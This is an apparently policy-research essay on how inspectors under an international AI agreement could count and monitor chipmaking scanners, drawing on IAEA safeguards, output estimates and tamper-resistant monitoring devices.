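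A domestic toolmaker meets the conditions of access and continuity at least as well as a foreign vendor. Reporting might even be easier to arrange, since a state that joined an agreement could order its own companies to report. But the toolmaker's records are not independent of the inspected state, at least in China. Aishengna's two shareholders are state-owned, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations to support state intelligence work. Naura has private investors and auditors who would object to false accounts, but they have no say over what the company may tell an inspectorate.

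A domestic toolmaker could falsify its records in two ways. It could enter lower counter readings for a scanner it had declared, but then the fab, the laser supplier and the parts warehouse would all need matching figures. Or it could leave a scanner out altogether. Omission is simpler because no one has to keep an invented history consistent for years, but the toolmaker would also have to hide the purchases of parts for the missing scanner. ASML could in principle omit a scanner too, but it would have to deceive its own government and auditors as well as the inspectorate.

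Records that the state controls are still useful, because outside evidence can contradict them. Before an agreement, a photograph of a Chinese scanner would show only that the machine existed. Once China had declared 20 scanners by serial number and building, a photograph of one that was not on the list would be evidence of a violation. The more detail a declaration contains, the harder it is to falsify without being caught.

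### How Aishengna came to light

Open records can provide basic details about a domestic toolmaker. China's corporate registry held such details about Aishengna for almost three years before a foreign news organisation connected the company with scanners. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that Aishengna was established in August 2023, had registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and belonged to Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. It had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations.

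Meanwhile, clues about the machine itself pointed to another company, Yuliangsheng. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner made mostly of Chinese parts. Corporate records listed the toolmaker SiCarrier as a Yuliangsheng shareholder. SiCarrier has reported links to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. Analysts could now follow Yuliangsheng, but they had no obvious reason to look at Aishengna.

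The link came from human sources. Ten months later, two sources described the production effort to The Information without naming the company, and within a day a single anonymous source gave Reuters the name. The records became useful only after the company was named. Corporate filings and job advertisements showed that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng shared an address in Shanghai, which supports the source's account that one had absorbed the other's staff.

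The records confirm that the company exists, has money and is close to a known scanner developer, but the evidence that it makes scanners still comes from the sources. The shared address gives satellite analysts and journalists a place to look, though a registered address may be an office far from the plant. The public records don't show how many machines there are or how much they run.

Analysts might find the next such company sooner by searching for firms with large state capital, no public business and the same address as a known toolmaker. But the Chinese government can make that search harder. Several Chinese corporate-data services restricted foreign access in 2023, and trade fairs can also be closed to outsiders. An article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, *中国「先端露光装置」のトップランナー／「SMEE（上海微電子装備）」の素顔* (2026), describes a domestic equipment fair in Wuxi that limits coverage by foreign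 media, unlike the better-known SEMICON China in Shanghai.

Open sources also produce false alarms. In late 2023 an SMEE shareholder claimed that the company had developed a 28-nanometre machine, then retracted the statement. Rumours in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year were never confirmed. Retellings of the same Financial Times report even disagree about which project is code-named "Mount Everest". TrendForce applies the name to the EUV effort, while Tom's Hardware's survey applies it to the immersion scanner at SMIC. An inspectorate that drew up its baseline from such reports could include nonexistent machines as well as miss real ones.

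### Other evidence that needs no access

**Insiders** (defectors, whistleblowers and talkative employees) are the only outside source that could reveal a tool's existence, location and rate of use all at once. Reuters learned from insiders that the Shenzhen prototype existed, where it was and what it could do, but published the story at least eight months after the team finished the machine. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already complete, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. He may still be right about production, but he could not have learned of the prototype from ASML's records, because ASML had not sold the machine.

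The project's security rules limit what any one insider can reveal. Recruits worked under false names, Huawei kept its teams apart, and people on sensitive tasks had restricted access to phones. Someone who calibrates lenses may know the work is going well but not how many scanners have left the plant.

Fragments can still support an estimate of the total. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If the numbers run consecutively from 1 and the observed ones are a random sample, a standard estimate is

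N ≈ m + m/k − 1

where N is the total produced, m the highest serial number seen and k the number of machines seen. Four scanners whose highest number was 15 would suggest a total of about 18. A toolmaker that expected this could number its machines at random, and insiders would be most likely to see the machines in ordinary fabs, not those in a hidden one.

A teardown of a chip on the market can show what a fab is able to make, as the study of SMIC's newest process did, but not which company built the scanner. According to the Tom's Hardware survey, China now makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines, so the chip in a Huawei phone is not evidence of a working Chinese scanner.

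Teardowns also reveal little about how many chips are being made. After a teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro showed in 2023 that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, American officials said they had seen no evidence that it could do so "at scale" (Fortune, 2024). Phone sales later help analysts estimate the number, but AI chips that go straight into government data centres are never sold in shops, where analysts could buy one.

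Satellite images can show where a state is building a new fab or toolmaking plant and roughly when it finishes, but not the tools inside. ASML's largest EUV scanner is 14 metres long and 4 metres high, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, small enough to fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The Shenzhen prototype is many times larger and fills most of a factory floor, but it is also indoors. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed making EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, which might be easier to spot, but the design remains an academic project.

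Electricity use is a good sign of whether a fab is operating, but not of which tools it contains. An immersion scanner draws roughly 100 to 200 kilowatts, while a large fab can draw 100 megawatts, so adding one scanner to such a fab raises the total by at most 0.2 percent. Normal variation in heating, cooling and production would hide that increase. China's grid companies are also state-owned, so outsiders have to infer power use from the heat and vapour that satellites detect.

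**Foreign components and customs data.** Every scanner needs a projection lens, so a reliable count of foreign lenses would set an upper limit on the number of Chinese scanners that use them. If Zeiss sells only to ASML, any Zeiss lens in a Chinese scanner must have come from an ASML machine or from ASML's stock of parts. Taking a lens from a working ASML scanner in China does not increase the country's total number of working scanners, but using one from a scrapped machine or a dealer abroad does.

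Customs statistics are a weaker check. Japan and the Netherlands publish exports by product and destination, but a single international category covers parts for all chipmaking machines. A rise in shipments could be parts for new scanners or for repairs to old etching machines. The figures also miss equipment already in China, where Reuters found auctions of older ASML lithography machines as recently as October 2025. Customs data can support a suspicion that new tools exist but seldom show where they are.

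**Photoresist.** The best outside measure of use may come from resist, the light-sensitive coating that every exposure needs. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for immersion resist, according to Tom's Hardware's article on Aishengna, and four Japanese companies dominate the wider class to which it belongs. The fab needs resist whoever built the scanner:

wafer passes ≈ resist used / resist per coating

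Assuming an illustrative one millilitre per coating, 1,000 litres of resist is enough for about a million immersion passes. Resist usually keeps for only months, so a fab would find it harder to stockpile than spare parts. Japanese suppliers also know which sites they deliver to, but customer confidentiality would be as much of an obstacle for them as it is for ASML. A fab could also send some of the resist on to another site.

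The estimate covers imported and domestic scanners together. Even a 10 percent error would equal the work of 30 machines in a fleet of 300, which is more scanners than China plans to build in 2026 and 2027 combined, on The Information's figures. The estimate could therefore reveal a large rise in national chip production but not a handful of hidden scanners. Like the other outside evidence, it gives inspectors some information, but much less than a vendor's list of machines and addresses would. It would also become less useful as Chinese resist improved. The chairman of one Chinese supplier, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of the country's core advanced resists in about five years.

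## How much one uncounted tool matters

Outside evidence could miss a few hidden scanners. Whether even one matters depends on how many AI chips it could make before anyone noticed, and on how many unmonitored chips an agreement could tolerate. Nuclear inspectors have long faced similar questions about missing plutonium, and their methods are a useful starting point.

### What inspectors would have to establish

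The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian nuclear material to make such weapons. It distinguishes between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness. Inspectors would need to check a list of chipmaking tools for both. They would have to confirm that the declared tools are where the state says they are and run as much as it says, and that the state has no others. They would also have to learn of any breach in time to act.

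Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. An inspector can read the serial number on a listed scanner, but visiting listed fabs cannot rule out an unlisted one. The IAEA concentrated on declared sites until the early 1990s, when the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states led it to examine each country's nuclear programme as a whole. It accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance, and aims to deter cheating through the risk of early detection. It therefore has to decide how much missing material it can tolerate overlooking, and for how long.

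### Significant quantities and timely detection

The IAEA judges how much nuclear material matters by the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium.

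These figures partly reflect policy. Moore (2025) warns in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* against reading them as the minimum needed for a weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which Moore thinks would be a huge burden on an underfunded agency.

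How often inspectors need to visit depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency cautiously assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives the working rule that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion within about the conversion time. They can take longer if they have already concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

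A hidden chipmaking tool makes more chips the longer it runs, whereas eight kilograms of missing plutonium is still eight kilograms a year later. A fixed number of tools would therefore be a poor significant quantity. It makes more sense to choose a number of unmonitored AI chips and calculate how long one tool would take to make them.

### What one scanner can make in a year

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a fab, or even its floor area, to put an upper limit on the chips it can produce. They do not calculate the limit, but for scanners it follows from a simple formula:

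wafers a year = wafers per hour × share of time in use × 8,760 / exposures per finished wafer

Here "wafers per hour" means wafer passes, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Multiplying the result by the number of good dies per wafer gives the yearly output of dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. An AI chip often contains more than one die.

If each finished wafer needs 40 exposures and yields 30 good dies, a scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 60 percent of the time can finish about 19,700 wafers a year, or 591,000 good dies. A slower scanner that exposes 60 wafers an hour and runs 30 percent of the time can finish about 3,900 wafers a year, or 118,000 good dies.

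Published figures suggest these inputs are reasonable. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* cites ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip made with immersion scanners, compared with nine using EUV. The count presumably covers only the layers with the finest patterns, since a whole chip needs more than nine exposures. SMIC's newest process is denser and probably needs more than 34.

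Speed and use vary more. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980 scanners, which China could still buy at the time, are perfectly capable of making 7-nanometre-class chips. The product notice *EUV Lithography System* (2015) puts the speed of one version of the scanner at 275 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives its uptime as more than 97 percent. But uptime includes hours when the machine is ready and has no wafers to expose, so use is lower. ASML's own immersion machines processed only 175 wafers an hour in 2010, according to Raaijmakers (2021), so a newcomer such as Aishengna could well be slower.

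The number of good dies depends heavily on their size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship AI chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the older 910C has two of about 665. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 140 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

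yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70 percent yield. The same density of defects would leave a yield of about 35 percent for the Ascend 950's dies and 18 percent for the 910C's, or about 50 and 14 good dies per wafer. The assumed 30 lies between them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each the speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so each of its two dies counts as about a quarter. The table uses that value for both examples and adds a theoretical ceiling, based on the published figures for the NXT:1980Di and the yield estimate for the Ascend 950.

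| | Slow scanner | Busy scanner | Theoretical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 60 | 150 | 275 |
| Share of time in use | 30% | 60% | 97% |
| Exposures per finished wafer | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Finished wafers a year | 3,900 | 19,700 | 68,700 |
| Good dies per wafer | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Good dies a year | 118,000 | 591,000 | 3.4 million |
| H100-equivalents a year | 30,000 | 148,000 | 860,000 |

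No fab could run a scanner at the ceiling, which nearly equals the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in total in 2026. The busy scanner is more realistic. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. That would take about 37 busy scanners, so one more would add just under 3 percent to that capacity.

The ceiling is almost 30 times the slow scanner's output, so a count of machines alone sets only a very loose limit. To tighten that limit, inspectors would need to know how fast each scanner works and how much it runs.

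### Why the real output would be lower

The formula gives an upper bound because a scanner cannot make a chip by itself. A hidden fab would also need process tools and a set of masks for each chip design. The dies then have to go into packages with memory. The scarcest item sets the limit:

AI chips ≤ the smallest of (logic dies / dies per chip), (memory stacks / stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

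High-bandwidth memory is currently the scarcest AI chip component in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that domestic high-bandwidth memory will be enough for only about 240,000. A single busy scanner could make enough logic dies for 296,000 chips. In 2025, Patel and colleagues similarly expected China to have the logic capacity for more than five million 910C chips in 2026, but only enough domestic memory for about 300,000. If a state already has more logic dies than it can use, a hidden scanner that makes more adds no AI chips.

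The memory shortage is not a dependable safeguard, though. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower, more plentiful memory, and others to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Domestic production is also growing quickly. Inspectors would do better to follow the IAEA's cautious practice and assume that the state has everything else it needs. Even then, some packages will inevitably fail. If a fifth do, as Epoch AI assumes in part of its model, the busy scanner's output falls to about 118,000 H100-equivalents.

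### How many missing chips would matter

How much one uncounted tool matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues calculate that the 16 H100s their draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they consider impractical. About 130 H100s could reach that limit in 90 days.

At 7.5 H100-equivalents per wafer, the dies for those 130 would come from about 17 wafers, fewer than the 25 that fit in a standard carrier. Counting scanners could not detect a loss that small. An agreement this strict would have to rely mainly on tracking chips, with tool monitoring as a check against large-scale secret production.

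If a looser agreement set the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching it in a 90-day run would take about 13,000 H100-equivalents. Producing them would require about 1,700 wafers, or 69,000 wafer passes. The busy scanner could complete those passes in about a month, and the slow one in a little over five months. If 13,000 H100-equivalents were the significant quantity, one hidden scanner would still matter, but inspectors would have some time to find it.

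Inspectors might have more trouble detecting unreported use of the declared machines. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which it leaves in small amounts. A state could similarly spread 69,000 unreported wafer passes over a fleet of 300 busy scanners. Such a fleet makes about 237 million passes a year, so the unreported ones would be only 0.03 percent of the total, and no plausible estimate from resist or spare parts would reveal them.

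About 4.5 million of the world's leading AI chips already have no traceable owner, as many as the busy scanner could make in 15 years. Until inspectors have located most of those chips, one missing scanner would be a minor part of the uncertainty.

### How much warning inspectors would get

Chips take months to make, which gives inspectors an advantage. In Epoch AI's model, it takes five months to turn a wafer into finished chips. The table uses that delay to estimate how long a state would need to have 13,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents ready for use, which is the counterpart of a conversion time.

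| What the state diverts | Rough time needed |
|---|---|
| Finished chips | Days or weeks, to install them |
| Wafers already in production | Up to five months |
| A working busy scanner | Six months |
| A working slow scanner | Ten months |
| A scanner not yet installed | Several months more, for installation and tuning |
| A toolmaking plant not yet built | Years |

Tracking tools therefore gives earlier warning than tracking chips, which is the best reason to track them even if the count is imprecise. Wasil and colleagues say detection should come before a state gains any meaningful advantage. If inspectors checked a fab every month, they could discover a misused scanner while its first wafers were still in production, and other governments would have several months to respond. If they checked once a year, the chips might already be running by the time they discovered it.

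Following the IAEA's rule for low-risk states, inspectors could visit less often if they were confident that the state had no hidden packaging plant.

### Which tools are worth counting

Scher and colleagues define chip manufacturing equipment to include machines for lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging. Tracking every machine would be a huge task, since a large fab contains hundreds. Tools of a given type are worth counting individually if advanced chips depend on them, each one accounts for a large share of output, and few companies can make them.

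Immersion and EUV scanners fit that description best. The list would need to include each scanner's configuration and measured speed as well as its serial number, because output differs between models. The immersion machine described in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* exposes 295 wafers an hour, 1.7 times as many as the 2010 model. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, owners can have any NXT machine upgraded to the latest technology, so inspectors would have to check the configuration and speed again after an upgrade.

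Etching and deposition machines are less suitable for counting individually. Multiple patterning depends on them, but a fab has many, and several Chinese companies make them. They would be more useful as a cross-check. For example, if a fab could etch twice as many wafers as its declared scanners could expose, inspectors would have reason to look for an undeclared scanner.

As long as memory is the main shortage, an uncounted set of machines for making the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory could allow more AI chips to be made than an uncounted scanner would. These connections run through the silicon and join the stacked dies. According to Patel and colleagues, China's largest memory maker had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary production lines to high-bandwidth memory as of September 2025.

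Bonding machines, which join the stacked dies, are harder to control. Patel and colleagues note that older models can do the same work, more slowly but at little extra cost. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to begin shifting from memory supply to chip performance by 2028, so the list of counted tools would need to be revised regularly. A sensible first list would cover every immersion and EUV scanner and the specialised memory tools, with spot checks of the rest.

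### Several independent checks

If one check misses a hidden tool, another may still catch it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a state would have to defeat all six. Their scheme concerns how states use AI chips, and they warn that a state could probably evade the technical layers until much more research is done.

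The same reasoning applies to tools if the checks are independent. If three checks each miss a hidden scanner half the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in eight. But if they all rely on the same toolmaker's records, one set of false records defeats all three, and the chance of missing the scanner stays at one in two. This is a serious danger where the state controls the toolmaker, the fab and the parts supplier.

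Chip monitoring would provide a further check, because a hidden scanner's chips are useful only once someone runs them. Large data centres are conspicuous, so a state that wanted to hide one year of the slow scanner's output might have to spread it over about 30 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each.

### Five test cases

A monitoring scheme might work well against one kind of cheating and fail against another. Five cases cover the main possibilities.

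- Case A: a declared tool runs more than declared. Suppose a state reports that a scanner with a speed of 150 wafers an hour works 30 percent of the time, when it really works 60 percent. The unreported half could yield 74,000 H100-equivalents a year. The machine is exactly where it should be, so only a reliable measure of use would expose the breach.

- Case B: an extra tool leaves a declared plant. A toolmaker reports 20 scanners and ships 21. If the extra machine is slow, it adds up to 30,000 H100-equivalents a year. Inspectors know where the plant is and have a chance to notice the machine before it reaches a fab.

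- Case C: a state builds a tool at an undeclared plant. Inspectors have no gate to watch and no production records to compare. The plant could also go on to make more machines, and five slow scanners would together match one busy one.

- Case D: an old foreign tool keeps running with domestic parts. The vendor may have lost track of it, or the state may have declared it scrapped. ASML's older machines are probably faster than the first Chinese ones, so a single revived scanner could be worth several new ones.

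- Case E: the state ends access. It expels the inspectors and disconnects their devices. Everyone knows at once that something is wrong, but that may not leave enough time to respond. A fab industry processing 60,000 advanced wafers a month would need less than a day's production to supply the logic dies for 13,000 H100-equivalents, and would have months of unfinished wafers on its lines when the inspectors left. More frequent inspections would not help much in this case. The other governments' warning time would depend mainly on how many tools and how much memory the state already had.

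## Monitoring devices fitted to the tools by treaty

Inspectors need a measure of a declared scanner's use to catch an owner who underreports it. A vendor gets such a measure from a live data connection. An agreement could try to replace the vendor's data by requiring a monitoring device on every listed tool, whoever built it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not specify a monitoring device for scanners. Such a device could use much the same methods the treaty lists for data centres, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

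### What a device could measure

A working scanner leaves several physical traces that a sensor could pick up.

| Quantity | Where the sensor could sit | What it shows | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-source pulses | On the tube between laser and scanner, or around the laser's power cable | Total exposure work | Lead the beam past the sensor |
| Wafer movements | At the opening where wafers enter the scanner | Wafer passes, one by one | Load wafers through another opening |
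| Electrical power | On the supply cable | Whether the scanner is idle or exposing | Add a second cable |
| Gas use | On the laser's gas line | Rough use over weeks or months | Connect a second supply |

Light-source pulses are probably the best single measure, because a scanner cannot expose a wafer without them. The laser of an immersion scanner is a separate unit, and a sensor on the tube connecting it to the scanner could detect a little stray light. Each pulse also needs a high-voltage discharge, so a coil around the power cable might count pulses without touching the beam. In an EUV machine, the pulses to count would be those of the laser that hits the tin droplets.

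A pulse counter and a wafer counter together are much harder to fool than either one alone. At the illustrative rate of 30,000 pulses per wafer pass, a busy scanner making 788,000 passes a year fires about 24 billion pulses. If the wafer counter showed only 394,000 passes, each pass would appear to take 60,000 pulses. The fab might be using unusually heavy doses of light or running many tests, but half the wafers might also be bypassing the counter, so inspectors would know to examine that machine.

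### From the sensor to the inspectorate

Inspectors also need to know that nobody altered a reading on its way to them. A device could protect its data as follows:

1. A small computer, in a sealed box with the sensor's electronics, adds the time and a running number to each reading.
2. It adds a hash of the previous record. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing a single character of the data changes it. Anyone who deletes or rewrites an old record therefore breaks the chain.
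3. It signs the new record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. It stores the signed records in two separate memories and sends encrypted totals to the inspectorate, perhaps once a day. If the connection fails, inspectors can collect the stored records on their next visit.

A valid signature proves which device produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the sensor was monitoring the scanner, because someone could unbolt the sensor and shine a lamp on it. Seals and cameras are meant to prevent this. A loop of optical fibre can tie the sensor to the machine, and an electronic seal on the loop records the time if the light stops. A camera can monitor the sensor and the cables around it. Switches inside the box can erase the secret key if anyone opens it.

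The key is a weak point because anyone who copied it could sign false records. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the protection of every hardware security module (a device made to guard such keys) they had obtained. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for securing chips. Baker and colleagues discuss keeping verification hardware separate from the AI chips it monitors, so each can specialise. The same approach would suit scanners, since inspectors could examine a small box with few functions far more thoroughly than a scanner's control computer.

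### Data interfaces that tools already have

Chipmaking tools already record much of what an inspectorate would want to measure. SEMI, the industry association that publishes the equipment standards, introduced SECS, a common format for messages between a tool and the fab's host computer, in the 1980s (SEMI, 2025). In the early 1990s, GEM, the Generic Equipment Model, gave tools from different makers a common set of states and events. When fabs moved to 300-millimetre wafers later that decade, GEM300 added rules for tracking wafer carriers and individual wafers. Compliance became mandatory for equipment vendors.

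SECS/GEM was poorly suited to large streams of sensor data, so in the 2000s SEMI added a second channel, Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA). A factory system can use EDA to get a list of a tool's sensors and subscribe to live readings from them. The latest version, Freeze 3, uses more compact data formats to transfer data faster. EDA runs alongside SECS/GEM, which fabs still use to control the tool.

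EDA could accommodate an inspectorate fairly easily. According to Cimetrix's *Introduction to EDA WhitePaper*, several independent clients can collect data from one tool. Fuchigami's *Next Gen SEMI EDA Standards* describes EDA's purpose as publishing data from any equipment to any data consumer. The suite's standard for authenticating and authorising clients, SEMI E132, could restrict an inspectorate's account to agreed items.

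Through these interfaces, a scanner could report when each carrier arrived, when each wafer entered and left, and which job it belonged to. It could also report pulse counts, operating states and software versions if the toolmaker made them available. Inspectors would need only a tiny part of the data a fab collects. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a forum post on fab data, describes volumes in the petabytes (thousands of terabytes) and lists temperature, pressure and power among the signals engineers follow.

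A Chinese scanner sold to SMIC probably needs the same interfaces, because it has to work with the fab's existing control system. If so, an agreement would not need a new data format for domestic tools.

### When the inspected state designed the tool

Data in a common format can still be false. The domestic toolmaker writes the scanner's software and could include a hidden setting that leaves certain wafers out of every report. The interface would then transmit the false count without any error.

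Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised when a car was being tested for emissions and cut pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting their own instruments to the exhaust and driving on ordinary roads. Similarly, an inspectorate could read a chipmaking tool's own logs or measure something outside the tool. It could also develop a monitoring device jointly with the state.

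#### Reading the tool's own logs

Logs are cheap to collect and give the most detail. Sharing them also has a precedent in arms control. Under the 1991 START treaty, as Scher and colleagues describe, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the telemetry from their missile tests. Each had to supply any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed to interpret the data. The side that built the missile also built the instruments, but the other could compare the data with its own radar and satellite observations.

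A fab needs accurate logs to run its production, so a state that gave inspectors false ones would have to keep a second set. A method for data centres could make keeping two sets harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information into or out of the cluster. The taps compute hashes of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. The operator sends those data to a facility that checks them without revealing them to the auditor.

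On a scanner, a tap between the tool and the host computer could do the same. Inspectors might pick one hour from the past month and ask for its original messages. If the fab had changed them, the hashes would no longer match. But the tool could have sent false messages through the tap while the true ones travelled over another cable. The hashes reveal only later changes, so inspectors would still need a physical measurement to test whether the messages were true when the tool sent them.

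#### Measuring from outside

A pulse counter or current sensor does not depend on the toolmaker's software. This is a decisive advantage for a domestic tool, because the state can write the software however it likes but cannot use the tool without firing its laser.

Inspectors would still have to understand the machine well enough to know that the sensor measures all of the light. ASML might give them the layout of its scanners, but with a scanner from a secretive state company, they would need to study drawings and look behind the panels before fitting the device. The IAEA handles a similar problem at nuclear plants by checking the design during construction. It has been doing so at a fuel plant in Japan and at Finland's underground repository for spent fuel, according to its August 2025 report on its inspection work. The comparable stage for a scanner would be assembly at the toolmaker's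 plant or installation in the fab.

Like a vendor's data, a pulse count would not show whether the wafers became phone chips or AI chips.

#### Building the device together

If neither side would trust a device made by the other, they could agree on an open design and build a batch of identical devices together. Each side would take some at random to examine in its own laboratory, and the rest would go onto the scanners. The examined devices would never go into a fab, because the other side could no longer be sure that they hadn't been altered.

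Inspecting a random sample of devices would probably reveal widespread tampering, but would probably miss a few doctored devices. Suppose the two sides build 330 devices for 300 scanners, and inspectors take 30 at random. If the state had doctored 33 devices, the inspectors would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time. If it had doctored three, they would miss all three about 75 percent of the time. By the earlier figures for a scanner that secretly doubles its use, three such scanners could yield 222,000 unreported H100-equivalents a year.

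The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a doctored chip when they take a device apart. In the University of Oxford paper *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey ways of checking that manufacturers have not compromised a chip. They consider attacks at every stage from design to manufacture and find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do most harm. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. They study whether a chip is trustworthy, not how many chips a fab makes, but monitoring devices contain chips too. The chips in a few hundred devices monitoring an AI agreement would surely warrant the strictest checks.

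*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes similar precautions for security devices attached to AI chips, with overseers in the factory and random testing afterwards. An attacker would have to tamper with several manufacturing machines unnoticed, corrupt the random selection so that the bad chips went to a compromised testing site, and then hope that a final round of sampling missed them.

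The same paper also suggests locking each manufacturing machine to one approved chip design, so that making a different one would require authorisation from a representative of an international body. This would address a pulse counter's inability to distinguish phone chips from AI chips. But a state that designed its own scanner and can repair it could build a way around the lock.

### Authentication, certification and information barriers

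A monitoring device has to provide two kinds of assurance, which nuclear arms control calls authentication and certification. Authentication assures the inspectorate that the device's reports are true, and certification assures the host state that the device does no harm and reveals no more than the two sides agreed.

Inspectors and the host state conflict over who may handle the monitoring device alone. If inspectors bring a sealed box from their own laboratory, the host may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter or a circuit that could disable the scanner, and will want to open it before letting it into a fab. Once the host's engineers have opened it in private, inspectors can no longer be sure that its readings are accurate. Joint construction and random sampling ease the conflict because each side can privately examine devices that will not later be used for monitoring.

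Inspectors can detect tampering more easily if they see every pulse, but such detailed readings would reveal a lot about the fab's process. The usual compromise is an information barrier, which takes the full measurement but displays only a simple result. From 2007, British and Norwegian experts worked together on such a device for nuclear warheads. It was designed to analyse the radiation from a container and show a green or red light, so that inspectors could confirm that it held weapons-grade plutonium without seeing the classified spectrum.

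Both sides have to trust the barrier's electronics, so designers try to keep them simple. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a radiation detector built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The chip is so old that its makers are very unlikely to have built in a backdoor for warhead inspections, and its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope.

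A barrier on a scanner could count every pulse and wafer but release only the monthly total, or only a green or red light showing whether the total was within 5 percent of the fab's declaration. The total is probably the better choice, because it reveals little more about the process and inspectors could add totals across the fab and compare them with resist deliveries. A red light would not show whether a discrepancy was small or large, or whether it came from a breach or a broken sensor.

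### How nuclear inspectors run unattended equipment

The IAEA shows that an international body can run this kind of equipment on a large scale. In 2023, it maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, verified 26,000 seals and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. Its staff still spent 14,302 days in the field. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA count that also includes 400 radiation and other sensors.

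At the end of June 2025, the IAEA's equipment register listed about 55,600 items, which had cost more than €259 million. The average item cost about €4,700, though the register includes laboratory and computer equipment as well as cameras. Even if the devices for one scanner cost €100,000, equipping 300 scanners would cost €30 million, probably less than one new immersion scanner. Upkeep would add to that. The IAEA expects that, from the late 2020s onwards, replacing its present equipment will cost more than past contributions have covered.

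Several IAEA systems could be adapted for fabs. Inspectors can check a new type of seal on the spot instead of sending it back to headquarters. Machine-learning software for reviewing camera images is approved for use at seven facilities in Canada. Laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a protected area, were in place at five facilities in four countries by the end of 2024. The IAEA also shares some equipment with national authorities, which have supplied cameras for joint use and written software to analyse the data. Its plans in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* include more remote monitoring and new kinds of camera.

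Seals and laser curtains work best on things that nobody needs to touch, such as casks of spent fuel. A scanner needs frequent maintenance, so technicians would have good reasons to open panels and cross the curtain. Inspectors would have to match each opening or crossing with a maintenance record, or watch the work by camera.

Online enrichment monitors are a closer model because they measure a process while it runs. In a uranium enrichment plant, one sensor on a pipe measures gamma rays from uranium-235, while others measure the pressure and temperature of the gas. Inspectors can calculate the proportion of uranium-235 from these readings without trusting the operator's control system or learning how the centrifuges work. The IAEA began using such a monitor at Natanz, in Iran, in 2016. It has since received an American-developed system that runs unattended and measures the enrichment and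 mass of uranium-235 in cylinders.

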